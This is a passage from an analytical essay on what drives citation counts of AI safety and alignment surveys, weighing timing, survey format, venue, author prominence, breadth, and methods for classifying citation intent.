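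Newman tested the model on 2,407 papers about the theory of networks, published between 1998 and 2008. The best fit had $r = 6.38$ and $\beta$ of about 0.78. With those values, the model predicts about 60 citations for a paper published 5% of the way through the sequence and fewer than 5 for one published halfway through. The real figures followed a similar pattern. The earliest tenth of the papers averaged 101 citations, and the next tenth, published only slightly later, averaged 26.

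*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) examines an extreme case from network physics, the paper that introduced scale-free networks (those in which a few points have a huge number of links). That paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers on the subject would suggest, close to the 9.46 that a related model predicts. Even if all 692 cited it, they would account for less than 6% of its 11,982 citations. Nearly all the rest came from papers mainly about something else. A well-known AI safety survey may likewise draw many of its citations from outside safety, in which case the number of safety papers is too small a denominator for its citation count.

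*First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, to test whether the earlier paper gets more citations regardless of who led it. The paper attributes the citation gap between men and women largely to who published first. Pairing is also a sensible way to compare surveys, because two papers on similar subjects have more in common than two picked from a whole field.

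Newman's result may not apply to surveys. He left review articles out of his data because their citation patterns tend to differ from those of other papers. He also found no first-mover effect in research on adult neural stem cells, where citations rose only in proportion to a paper's age. The early papers on that topic belonged to an existing literature on neural stem cells, so researchers always had other work to cite.

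AI alignment already had quite a few overviews by 2023. Juric and colleagues list eight works as general surveys of AI safety, the oldest from 2013. One of them, from 2014, surveys possible responses to catastrophic risk from AGI, so the Everitt survey was not the first. But when explaining their approach, Juric and colleagues single out only the Everitt survey as a general survey of the field. When the Everitt survey was a couple of years old, a forum commenter wrote that it was the only literature review they had seen, and that they didn't much like how it was organised. It may have benefited from being the one recent survey that people had heard of.

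Language model alignment is a better candidate for a new field, though it also grew out of older work, including RLHF, which goes back to at least 2017. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds 25 arXiv papers on RLHF in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to RLHF changing from a safety topic to standard practice. That growth would have greatly increased the number of papers that could cite Casper and colleagues' survey of RLHF, but many of the new papers may have had little to do with safety.

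### Testing the effects on the sample

In Newman's version of the model, if one paper comes $i$-th in a field and another comes $j$-th, the first should collect citations faster than the second by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{j}{i}\right)^{\beta}$$

and this ratio stays the same however long the field lasts. The conference study gives a rough idea of where each survey falls in the order. Only 215 of its 2,328 safety papers, or 9%, date from before 2024. Surveys from autumn 2023 came after ChatGPT but before more than nine-tenths of this literature.

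Shen and colleagues posted their survey in September 2023, when the conferences' running total was about 190. Shi and colleagues posted theirs in December 2024, when it was about 570. With Newman's value of $\beta$, the Shen survey should gain citations about 2.4 times as fast as the Shi survey even if readers think they are equally good, so a twofold difference in their citation rates wouldn't show that researchers preferred the Shen survey. Both surveys cover language models and they share seven authors, so they are one of the better pairs in the sample for isolating the effect of an early start.

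The Shen and Ji surveys, by contrast, are useful to compare because they appeared only 34 days apart. At the conferences' 2023 rate, about nine safety papers would be published in that time, compared with more than 2,100 in the following years, so the pools of papers that could cite each survey differ by less than 1%.

The first-mover effect should also be small. If the conference papers give the right order, the model predicts that the Shen survey would gain citations about 4% faster than the Ji survey. Under the less favourable assumption that the field began from nothing on the day of ChatGPT's release and its output then grew linearly, the advantage would be about 18%. Even that is probably too high, because for a head start to build up, other researchers would have had to read the survey, write papers that cited it and post them within five weeks.

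Timing could explain a lead of up to about a fifth for the Shen survey, but it couldn't explain a lead for the Ji survey, because both timing effects favour the Shen survey as the earlier paper. The Ji survey had 331 citations in April 2026. If the Shen survey had 370 in the same database that month, timing alone could explain the difference, but if it had 150 or 700, the cause would have to be the surveys themselves, their authors or where they appeared. Telling these cases apart requires a count for the Shen survey from the same source and month.

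Yearly citation counts for the Amodei agenda and the Everitt survey, from before and after November 2022, could show how the larger pool of citing papers affected older work. The totals that most websites display aren't broken down by year, so it remains an open question whether either paper kept its share of the pool.

A rising citation curve can be misleading because the number of safety papers has also grown. Suppose that 10% of the safety papers at the three conferences, or about 5 papers, cited the Amodei agenda in 2022. At the same share, the agenda would have 74 citations from the 2025 conferences. If it had 15 instead, its yearly citations would have tripled after ChatGPT, even though the share of safety papers citing it had fallen from 10% to 2%.

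Newman's correction accounts for both timing effects. He compared each paper with roughly a hundred others published around the same time and calculated how many standard deviations its citation count was above their average. Papers published at the same time have the same pool of potential citing papers and the same head start. On this measure, a 2006 paper with 63 citations scored 7.2, while a famous 1998 paper with 2,623 citations scored 7.1.

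For the Ji survey, the comparison group would be about a hundred alignment papers from autumn 2023. Most would report experiments or new methods, because few surveys came out at any one time. A high score would show that the survey did better than its contemporaries, but part of the reason might be that it was a survey.

### What else changed after 2022

The subject of the research changed along with its volume. ETO counts more than 130,000 articles on language models from 2019 to 2024, with yearly output up 886%. Everitt and colleagues wrote about AGI, and Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents in machine learning systems generally. An author who needs a reference on chatbot safety has reason to prefer a survey with "large language model" in its title. If the Shen survey now gains citations faster than the Everitt survey, that could be because most people work on its subject, and its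 date may matter little.

Comparing surveys on the same subject, such as the Shen and Shi surveys, removes much of this problem. Dividing the pool by topic can also show whether the Everitt survey has kept its share among papers about AGI. If it has, but its share of the literature as a whole has fallen, the field has probably moved toward other subjects, and newer surveys haven't replaced it among its intended readers.

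The people writing safety papers changed too. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the conference study were connected to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracks. In 2026, 16% were (150 of the 954 with available full text). Researchers new to a subject may rely more on surveys for background than those who already know the original papers. If so, surveys would have gained more citations from the boom than other safety papers, but the conference study didn't examine what the papers cited.

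Reference lists have also been getting longer, which leaves more room to cite a survey. If 3 in every 100 papers cite a given survey both before and after the boom, but the average list grows from 30 references to 60, the survey's share of all references halves, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Dividing the survey's citations by the total number of references would correct for longer lists, provided the database had extracted the lists completely in both periods.

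## Statistical studies: survey format, venue, author prominence and breadth

Timing can't explain a large citation gap between two surveys that come out in the same month, because the same later papers can cite both. It also can't explain why a survey would collect more citations than an experimental paper of the same age. Four other factors might explain these differences. Authors may prefer citing surveys to citing other types of paper, a respected journal or conference may bring a survey more readers, well-known authors may draw attention to it, and a survey of many subjects may be relevant to more people.

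Researchers have measured the effects of survey format, venue and author prominence on citations across science or across AI as a whole. Safety surveys make up at most a tiny part of their data, so the results indicate how large each effect could plausibly be but don't explain why a particular survey was cited often.

### Survey format

An author can cite one survey instead of a dozen separate papers. Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero (2018) write in *Overcitation and overrepresentation of review papers in the most cited papers* that reviews attract extra citations because good ones help people starting work in a new area, and because citing a review is easier than reading, judging and sorting the original research.

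In the 35 largest subject categories of a major index of science journals, which together held about 14 million publications from 2000 to 2015, the average review had 2.95 times as many citations as the average research article. The multiple ranged from 1.34 to 6.74 depending on the subject. Kousha and Thelwall (2022) report in *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* that it was much higher in electrical engineering, applied physics and materials science than in oncology, surgery or mathematics. Reviews also made up a growing share of the most cited 0.1% of papers, rising from less than a fifth in 1990 to around 40% in 2010.

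The advantage tends to be larger in subjects with few reviews, perhaps because each review has less competition. Electrical engineering fits this pattern, since only 0.47% of its publications were reviews. Mathematics is an exception, with an even lower share (0.14%) but a small advantage.

Part of the measured advantage may come from how the index classified papers. Until February 2010, it automatically counted any paper with more than 100 references as a review. Papers with long reference lists tend to collect more citations anyway, so this rule would have moved some well-cited research articles into the review category.

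A newer study is closer to the present and uses Semantic Scholar, the probable source of the 331 citations for the survey by Ji and colleagues. Smyth and Cunningham (2025), in *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?*, analysed nearly 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year:

$$\text{NCI}_i = \frac{C_i}{\overline{C}_{f,y}}$$

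A paper with a normalised citation index (NCI) of 1 has the average number of citations for its field and year. Most papers fall below 1 because a few highly cited ones pull the average up.

Smyth and Cunningham distinguished three kinds of review. A systematic review follows an explicit procedure for finding and selecting studies, a meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies, and a narrative review is less formal and leaves room for the writer's judgement. The table gives the median NCI for each kind in two periods, with its ratio to the median for regular papers in brackets.

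| Type of paper | 2000–2009 | 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 1.401 (3.4) | 0.808 (1.8) |
| Systematic review | 1.038 (2.5) | 0.858 (1.9) |
| Narrative review | 0.599 (1.4) | 0.693 (1.5) |
| Regular paper | 0.417 | 0.449 |

Smyth and Cunningham conclude that the citation advantage of reviews is declining, and they think this is probably because there are now too many reviews. Between 2000 and 2024, the yearly number of systematic reviews rose 40-fold and the number of meta-analyses 29-fold, while regular papers increased 2.6-fold. The citation advantage began to decline around 2010, when software for producing these two kinds of review became available. The timing fits their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

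Their general conclusion doesn't hold for narrative reviews, the closest match to the AI safety surveys. The citation advantage of narrative reviews grew slightly, and their number rose only 4.4-fold. If oversupply reduces the advantage, it may still affect AI safety surveys, because reviews' share of all papers has been growing especially quickly in computer science, by 4 to 5% a year.

The multiple of 1.5 for narrative reviews compares medians, while Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero's much larger 2.95 compares means, which a few very highly cited reviews can raise. Narrative reviews made up 2.3% of the papers in Smyth and Cunningham's data but more than 8% of the top 1% by NCI. Writing a survey seems to raise a paper's typical citation impact modestly and its chance of a very high count considerably more.

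The survey format could account for anything from a quarter of the Ji survey's 331 citations to almost all of them, depending on the multiple and the baseline used. The average AI safety article has 28 citations, according to ETO, the Georgetown project. At 2.95 times that average, a survey would have about 83 citations, and at the highest multiple, 6.74, it would have 189. If the baseline is instead the 47.8 citations that *Benchmark of Benchmarks* found for papers on language model safety, the highest multiple gives 322.

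Length is the main confound, since a survey is usually long and has many references. Kousha and Thelwall describe a meta-analysis of 18 studies that found a correlation of 0.31 between an article's length and its citations. Most studies in their review, including one of 9,458 articles on artificial intelligence, also link longer reference lists to more citations.

Whether to correct for length depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to write a survey should not correct for length, because a survey will be long anyway. Someone who wants to know if readers prefer surveys as such should compare them with equally long papers of other kinds. The survey by Anwar and colleagues would be hard to compare this way, because it is over a hundred pages long and arguably a research agenda.

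The sampled papers add little evidence on format. They include only two agendas, and the only citation count available for one of them, the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues, is zero, which cannot be correct.

### Venue

A respected journal or conference could raise a survey's citations by bringing it readers and by assuring them that reviewers have checked it. In *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) compared how well a paper's venue and its early citations predict its later citations. They used Semantic Scholar's yearly citation counts for papers from 2016 to 2019 in three collections: PubMed (biomedicine), arXiv, and the ACL Anthology (computational linguistics).

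Early citations predicted later citations far better than venue did. Among 3,710 ACL Anthology papers from 2016, citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2019. Appearing at ACL, the field's leading conference, had a correlation of only 0.07 with citations in 2019. The highest correlation for any venue was 0.12, for the journal TACL.

A second comparison used average citations in the fourth year after publication. PubMed papers from 2016 with at least 20 citations in their first full year averaged 56, compared with 30 for papers in *Science* and 28 for those in *Nature*.

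Church and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts a paper's percentile in the fourth year from its venue and early citations. For ACL Anthology papers from 2016, appearing in TACL raised the prediction by 6.8 percentile points, and appearing at a workshop lowered it by 6.1. Having ten or more early citations rather than none raised the prediction by 54.6 points.

Venue is more important than the low correlations make it look. Papers from the main ACL conference averaged 18.7 citations in the fourth year, compared with 3.8 for workshop papers. The correlation is still small because only about a tenth of the papers came from the main conference and citation counts vary greatly among papers at the same venue.

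Early citations are also a poor alternative to venue as an explanation for later citations, however well they predict them. A paper's first-year count already reflects the effects of its subject, quality, venue and authors' fame. Even if a survey is cited often in its second year because it was cited often in its first, we still need to explain the first-year citations.

Better venues presumably select better papers, so quality is the usual confound when estimating a venue's effect on citations. An experiment at the 2014 conference now called NeurIPS suggests that this selection is rather noisy. Church and colleagues recount that the organisers sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which agreed more often than chance would predict, but surprisingly little. A follow-up study found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers.

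For the surveys in the sample, whether citations came before or after journal publication matters more than any of these figures. Most of the surveys gathered their early citations as preprints, so journal acceptance can't have caused those citations. The Ji survey was on arXiv for about two years or more before its journal version appeared. The survey by Everitt and colleagues is an exception, because its first-page footnote refers readers to a conference version.

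Journal publication might still affect later citations. One could test this by comparing the Ji survey's monthly citations before and after the journal version appeared with the Shen survey's over the same months. If only the Ji survey's citation rate rose relative to its earlier trend, journal publication would be a plausible cause. The test would need a database that merges the two versions of the Ji survey. Otherwise, the preprint would appear to lose citations when papers cited the journal version instead.

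### arXiv's rule for new surveys

Surveys can no longer collect citations on arXiv in this way before peer review. At the end of October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science category accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Moderators had previously accepted such papers at their discretion, according to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*.

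arXiv's stated reason was a flood of submissions. In the passage that HKUST Library quotes, arXiv blames language models for making papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results, and describes the problem as particularly bad in computer science. There is some independent support for this. Smyth and Cunningham counted words that language models overuse, such as "delve", in abstracts from 2024. Among the papers with the strongest signs of AI use, narrative reviews scored higher than regular papers, but the difference was only about 10%.

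All eleven sampled papers first appeared before the rule. A similar survey today would appear later, and in a fast-growing field the delay could reduce its citations. Suppose the rule had applied in October 2023 and a journal had accepted the Ji survey at the end of 2025. The three large machine learning conferences accepted 2,113 safety papers from 2024 onwards, and more than half of them, the 1,114 from 2024 and 2025, would have come out too early to cite the survey. Other surveys might also have become the usual ones to cite in the meantime.

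Authors can still put a survey on their own websites or on another preprint server while they wait for reviews. Google Scholar would probably include such a copy, but Crossref probably wouldn't. More surveys could have split records, and their citation counts could differ between databases even more than the Ji survey's do.

The rule also makes the classification of papers matter in practice. It would cover a position paper such as the one by Ngo and colleagues. A research agenda isn't obviously either a review or a position paper, so moderators would have to decide. Authors now have a reason to emphasise the new parts of a paper that mostly reviews other people's work, which would make surveys harder to identify from their titles and abstracts.

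Older surveys may benefit, because fewer new ones will compete with them on arXiv. Surveys from before and after the rule will also be difficult to compare because new arXiv surveys in computer science will all have passed peer review. A higher average citation count could therefore reflect the loss of the weakest surveys rather than growing interest in surveys.

### Author prominence

A well-known name can lead people to open a paper and make it safer to cite. But famous authors may also write better surveys, have more people to publicise them and work in larger teams. A study that only compares famous authors with unknown ones measures the combined effect of all these factors.

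In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* (2014), Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang separated the effect of status from that of quality by tracking citations to articles that scientists had published before the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American research funder, appointed them as investigators. An article can't improve after publication, so if its citations rise relative to those of similar articles by other people, its author's new status is a likely cause. Citations did rise, but the effect was small and short-lived. It was larger when an article's quality was harder to judge, and for scientists who had lower standing before their appointment.

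The same reasoning could apply to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda. Its first two authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, helped found the AI company Anthropic in 2021. A rise in the paper's share of citations after that might reflect their new standing. But the release of ChatGPT in 2022 may also have affected citations, so a comparison group of other safety papers from 2016 would be essential. Author status could affect citations of surveys more than citations of the articles in the medical study, because few people check the quality of a hundred-page survey before citing it.

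*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch et al., 2025) looked at 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 and identified their funders from the acknowledgements.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None recorded | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

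All the papers come from selective conferences, so differences in venue quality can't account for most of the citation gap. Industry-funded papers had twice the median citations of papers with other funding. The difference was larger between papers with public or non-profit funding and those with no recorded funding, at more than four times, which suggests that being well resourced may matter more than having a famous company as a sponsor.

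Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is about 1.8%.

They also say that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of other funded papers and 2% of unfunded ones. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number $h$ such that $h$ papers have at least $h$ citations each. It normally grows more slowly than the group, so a large group gets a lower percentage even if its papers are just as well cited. The group with public or non-profit funding was more than five times as large as the industry group. The medians are better evidence, although they don't adjust for a paper's year or subject.

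Acknowledgements do not reliably show who funded a paper. A company's own researchers may have no outside grant to acknowledge, so their paper could be counted as unfunded. Industry-funded papers may also be cited for accompanying resources, such as software and datasets. Gnewuch and colleagues give the example of the paper on PyTorch, Meta's widely used machine learning library, but surveys do not come with comparable software.

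Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared research from five AI companies and six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for each paper by author affiliation, so if half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received half of the paper and half of its citations.

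The companies averaged 78 citations per generative AI paper, compared with 22 for the universities. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than any of the universities. Strauss and colleagues found that, after adjusting for topic, corporate papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%.

Average citations per paper vary too much between companies for corporate affiliation to be a consistent advantage. OpenAI averaged 278 and Microsoft 32, barely more than the University of Washington's 30. These averages also depend on a few papers. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to omit OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by nearly three-quarters.

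Affiliation is also hard to separate from content. For example, people who train language models would have had good reason to cite that missing paper even if its authors had been unknown.

Promotion is distinct from author prominence, because someone with a large following can publicise a paper by unknown authors. In *Tweets to Citations* (2024), Iain Weissburg and colleagues matched each of more than 8,000 machine learning papers shared by two popular Twitter accounts with a similar paper that the accounts hadn't shared. The median citation count of the shared papers was two to three times as high as that of the comparison papers.

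The difference is strikingly large, but the account owners chose which papers to share. If they were good at spotting papers that other researchers would find useful, those papers would have done better than the matched ones even without being shared. Matching on venue, date and subject can't fully remove this problem, because papers that match on all three can still differ in how interesting they are. Choosing the papers to share at random would give much stronger evidence.

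Some authors promoted their own surveys in the sample, for example with forum posts announcing the Ji survey and the overview of catastrophic risks. These posts are weak evidence of prominence, since anyone can write one, but a well-known author's post will probably reach more readers.

Having more authors can raise a survey's citation count even if none of them is famous, because together they will write more later papers that can cite it. The arXiv record of the Ji survey lists 25 people, while Everitt and Ngo each had two co-authors. If each of the 25 cited the survey in four papers that no other member of the group co-wrote, this would produce 100 citations, or 30% of the 331. The real figure is likely to be lower, because research groups publish together. To check, one can remove every citing paper that shares an author with the survey and count the rest.

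Removing those papers would not remove citations from colleagues, students and friends. A large team knows more people, some of whom will cite the survey because they heard about it directly. This is partly promotion and partly how researchers ordinarily learn about each other's work.

### Breadth

A survey of many subfields has more potential citing papers. If $P_k$ is the number of later papers in subfield $k$ and $q_k$ is the share of those papers that cite the survey, its expected number of citations is

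$$C = \sum_k P_k\, q_k$$

Covering another subfield adds a term to the sum. But authors in that subfield may prefer a specialised survey, which lowers $q_k$ for the broad survey.

A hypothetical example shows how the two effects can cancel out. Ten subfields each produce 200 later papers. A broad survey covers all ten, and 3% of the papers in each cite it, giving it 60 citations. A specialised survey covers one subfield, where 20% of the papers cite it, giving it 40. Other people then publish specialised surveys of five subfields, and the broad survey's share in those five falls to 1%. It now also has 40 citations, 10 from those five subfields and 30 from the other five.

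The survey by Casper and colleagues could be such a rival. It covers RLHF in detail, while the surveys by Ji and by Shen cover training from human feedback as one topic among many. An author making a general remark about alignment could cite either broad survey, but one writing about a particular flaw in RLHF has more reason to cite Casper and colleagues. Because RLHF research grew after 2021, this one subfield may have more papers that could cite a survey than several smaller subfields combined, so the number of subfields a survey covers is a poor measure of its audience.

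Breadth also helps only if people in each subfield come across the survey. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics at twelve conferences. They classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. A survey relevant to the safety and mixed papers would have a pool of 3,483 papers that might cite it. Covering ethics properly as well would increase that pool by 85%.

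Many of those extra papers might never cite it. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people in the same community, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two communities. Someone who studies bias in hiring software may not see a survey that circulates among alignment researchers, even if it has a good chapter on fairness.

The separation is less complete than it looks from those figures. 51% of authors with at least two papers fell into the mixed category, so many people have touched on both subjects. Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship rather than citations. People often cite researchers they would never write a paper with, and a survey is the kind of paper they might use to learn about an unfamiliar subject.

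None of the statistical studies discussed here tests whether broader surveys receive more citations. The closest evidence is earlier work, mentioned by Miranda and Garcia-Carpintero, suggesting that science journals with a wide scope have higher citation rates than specialised or applied ones. But a journal's scope differs from a survey's, and the prestige of *Nature* and *Science*, which are both general journals, could explain the result.

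A proper test would count the subfields that each survey covers in reasonable depth, sort its citing papers by subfield, and compare it with specialised surveys from about the same month. It would also need to control for length, because broad surveys are usually long and a correlation between breadth and citations could reflect the correlation between length and citations.

### Why the sample can't separate the causes

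The obvious way to weigh the four explanations against each other would be a regression on the sampled papers, such as

$$\log(1 + C_i) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 F_i + \beta_2 V_i + \beta_3 P_i + \beta_4 B_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $C_i$ is a paper's citation count; $F$, $V$, $P$ and $B$ stand for format, venue, prominence and breadth; and $\varepsilon_i$ is everything else. Each $\beta$ after the first estimates the effect of one cause with the others held constant. A fair comparison would also have to include timing as a fifth cause.

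The regression can't be run at present because only one of the eleven papers has a credible citation count. Complete counts from a single database wouldn't be enough either, because the regression would have to estimate five numbers from eleven papers, some of which share authors and so aren't independent.

The possible causes also occur together. Both agendas have well-known lead authors, so a difference between surveys and agendas could be an effect of prominence. The broadest surveys tend to have long author lists. If every famous author had written a broad survey and every unknown author a narrow one, no statistical method could separate the effect of prominence from the effect of breadth.

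For a cause that divides the papers into two groups of sizes $n_1$ and $n_0$, the standard error of its estimated effect is

$$\text{SE}(\beta_j) = \sigma \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_0}} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - R_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ measures how much citations vary for other reasons, and $R_j^2$ is the share of the variation in this cause that the other three causes predict. The last factor grows as the causes become more closely related.

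Suppose that six of the papers have famous authors and five don't, that $\sigma = 1$ (so papers typically differ from the prediction by a factor of up to about 2.7), and that the other causes predict 80% of the variation in prominence. The standard error is then about 1.35 on the logarithmic scale. With so few papers, the 95% confidence interval extends about 27-fold in each direction. If the estimate were that fame triples citations, the interval would range from a ninefold reduction to an 80-fold increase.

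The format groups are even more uneven, with nine surveys and two agendas. Anwar and colleagues describe their paper in a way that would justify classifying it as an agenda, and that change alone could reverse the sign of the estimate.

A sample of well-known papers can also make breadth and author fame look negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated among surveys in general. If people notice a survey because it is either broad or by famous authors, the well-known surveys by unknown authors will tend to be broad. The sample also leaves out surveys that have the same characteristics but were rarely cited.

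With 200 surveys, half by famous authors and half by unknown ones, and the other assumptions unchanged, the interval would shrink to a factor of about 1.9 in each direction. For an estimated threefold effect, it would run from about 1.6 to 5.6, which would at least establish that surveys by famous authors are cited more. The sample would be useful only if it included surveys that hardly anyone cited, like the uncited ones in SurveyBank.

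## Citing passages: background mention or use

Knowing why one survey has more citations than another doesn't tell us how the citing papers used them. That requires reading the sentences around the citations. Researchers have sorted citations this way by hand since at least the 1970s, and they now also use software that can label thousands at a time.

In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan drew the distinction that matters most for surveys, between citations a reader needs to understand the citing paper and perfunctory ones, which mainly acknowledge that someone else has worked in the same area. Their follow-up study of theoretical physics, *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties* (1978), tested whether the classification was reproducible and reported differences between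 specialties and between parts of the world. The share of perfunctory citations measured in physics is therefore weak evidence of the share in AI safety.

### Categories, data and accuracy

Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames*, sorted citations in computational linguistics into six functions. Two trained annotators labelled all 1,436 citations in 52 papers. Because some functions were rare, the team then searched another 133 papers for likely examples, which added 533 citations.

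Cohan, Ammar and colleagues (2019), at the institute that runs Semantic Scholar, later built SciCite, a larger dataset with only three categories. In *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications*, they argued that many of the older categories were too rare to be useful. The last column of the table shows roughly where each of the six functions would go in their scheme.

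| Function | Meaning | Share of the 1,969 citations | SciCite category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Relevant information about the subject | 52% | Background |
| Uses | The citing paper uses the work's data or methods | 19% | Method |
| Comparison or contrast | Similarities to the work or differences from it | 17% | Result comparison, if it concerns results |
| Motivation | The work illustrates a need for certain data, goals or methods | 5% | Background |
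| Extension | The citing paper extends the work's data or methods | 4% | Background |
| Future | The work is a possible direction for later research | 3% | Background |

The true share of background citations in computational linguistics is probably somewhat higher than 52%, because of the extra search for rare functions. SciCite covers 11,020 citations from 6,627 papers in computer science and medicine. Of these citations, 58% are background, 29% method and 13% result comparison. The background share is a little higher than 52% partly because SciCite defines the category more widely.

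*Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016), an early version of the study by Jurgens and colleagues, also distinguished citations that are essential for understanding a paper's contribution from those that position the paper among other work. Most citations of a broad survey are presumably of the second kind.

Jurgens and colleagues ran their classifier on 134,127 citations and found background citations mostly in introductions, motivation sections and reviews of related work. The results also showed that when the main computational linguistics conferences began to allow unlimited references in 2010 and 2011, authors responded by adding proportionally more citations unrelated to their methods. A survey is an easy reference to add when there is no limit, so its citation count could rise after such a change even if no more people used it.

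Researchers usually report a classifier's accuracy as an F1 score. If $P$ is precision (the share of the labels it assigns that are correct) and $R$ is recall (the share of true cases it finds), then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Macro F1 is the average of this score across all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The table gives macro F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

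| Classifier | Six functions | SciCite |
|---|---|---|
| Jurgens and colleagues, as tested by Cohan and colleagues | 54.6 | 79.6 |
| Cohan and colleagues | 67.9 | 84.0 |
| Best specialised systems of 2022 (six functions) and 2024 (SciCite) | 76.5 | 89.5 |
| General language model, 2025, without extra training | 61.7 | 80.4 |
| The same model after training on labelled citations | 68.5 | 86.8 |

The last three rows come from *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025), which tested twelve freely available language models small enough to run on a desktop computer. Training the best of them on a few thousand labelled citations improved its results considerably, but it still did worse than the specialised systems. Larger models might do better.

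The averages don't show how weak the classifier by Cohan and colleagues was at detecting motivation citations. It found only two of the seven in the six-function test set. Seven is far too few for a reliable estimate, but motivation is the function we'd most want to detect, because a survey that persuades someone to study a problem would often be cited as motivation in the resulting paper. The classifier also tended to label other kinds of citation as background, probably because background citations dominated its training data.

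Judging a citation by its sentence alone causes further errors. Jurgens and colleagues describe a paper that introduces a dataset linking German nouns to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The paper cites ImageNet only in the next sentence, which explains what it is. That sentence looks like background on its own, and readers need the previous sentence to see that the new dataset is built on ImageNet. A paper could easily use a survey's categories in one sentence and cite the survey in the next.

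### How far human readers agree

People also disagree about what a citation is for, which limits how accurate any classifier can be. In *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?* (2026), two or three trained annotators labelled the purpose of each of 998 citations and agreed completely on 646 of them, or 65%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers often report a corrected figure such as Cohen's kappa:

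$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.596 for the 998 citations. In *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a language model's labels matched the majority view of three human annotators with a kappa of 0.60. This level of agreement is good enough to compare large groups of citations, but the label on any single citation is still quite uncertain.

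The categories also differ between studies. *Citing Less Critically* uses three: supporting, contrasting and mentioning. Under that scheme, a citation of the survey by Casper and colleagues for the claim that RLHF has serious flaws could count as supporting, because the survey backs up the claim. In SciCite the same citation would be background, so a finding that "60% of a survey's citations are background" means little without the study's definitions. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), an update of Bornmann and Daniel's review, concluded that results from different studies aren't comparable because the schemes, methods and datasets vary so much.

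Two newer approaches use more than the sentence that contains the citation. *MasterSet* (2026) covers AI papers and treats repeated citation in a paper's motivation, methods, experiments and discussion as a sign that the paper depends on the cited work. *Crystal* (2026) has a language model rank all of a paper's references against one another and rate each as low, medium or high impact. The model does this three times, and *Crystal* uses each reference's most frequent rating.

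Ranking references against each other makes sense for surveys. An introduction may describe every work it cites as important, but a ranking must place a survey cited in the first paragraph above or below the dataset the experiments depend on. But a survey could have a real effect on a paper and still rank below twenty more specific references. *Crystal* also gets its citing papers and citation passages from Semantic Scholar, so it misses any citation that Semantic Scholar has missed.

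### Semantic Scholar's highly influential label

Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" label goes back to Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015), in *Identifying Meaningful Citations*. They took 465 citations from a collection of about 20,000 computational linguistics papers, and an expert sorted them into four types:

- related work
- comparison
- using the work
- extending the work

They called the first two types of citation incidental and the last two important. The type describes each citation rather than the cited paper. They illustrated all four types with citations of a single 2002 paper on a training method. One author mentions the paper in a list of related work, another uses the method as a baseline, a third follows it and a fourth extends it.

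Only 14.6% of the 465 citations were important. On a subset, two experts agreed about whether a citation was important 93.9% of the time. This task was easier than the one above, where agreement was 65%, because it had only two options and one was much more common. If both experts had labeled 14.6% of citations "important" at random, they would have agreed about 75% of the time, so kappa is roughly 0.76, which is still good.

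The software used twelve features to predict the experts' labels. Valenzuela and colleagues tested each feature separately to see how much it contributed, each time requiring the software to find 90% of the important citations.

| Feature used alone | Precision |
|---|---|
| Number of mentions in each section of the citing paper | 0.37 |
| Total number of mentions | 0.30 |
| At least one author in common | 0.22 |
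| Phrases such as "we follow" or "we used" | 0.22 |
| Mention in a table or caption | 0.20 |
| Similarity between the two abstracts | 0.14 |

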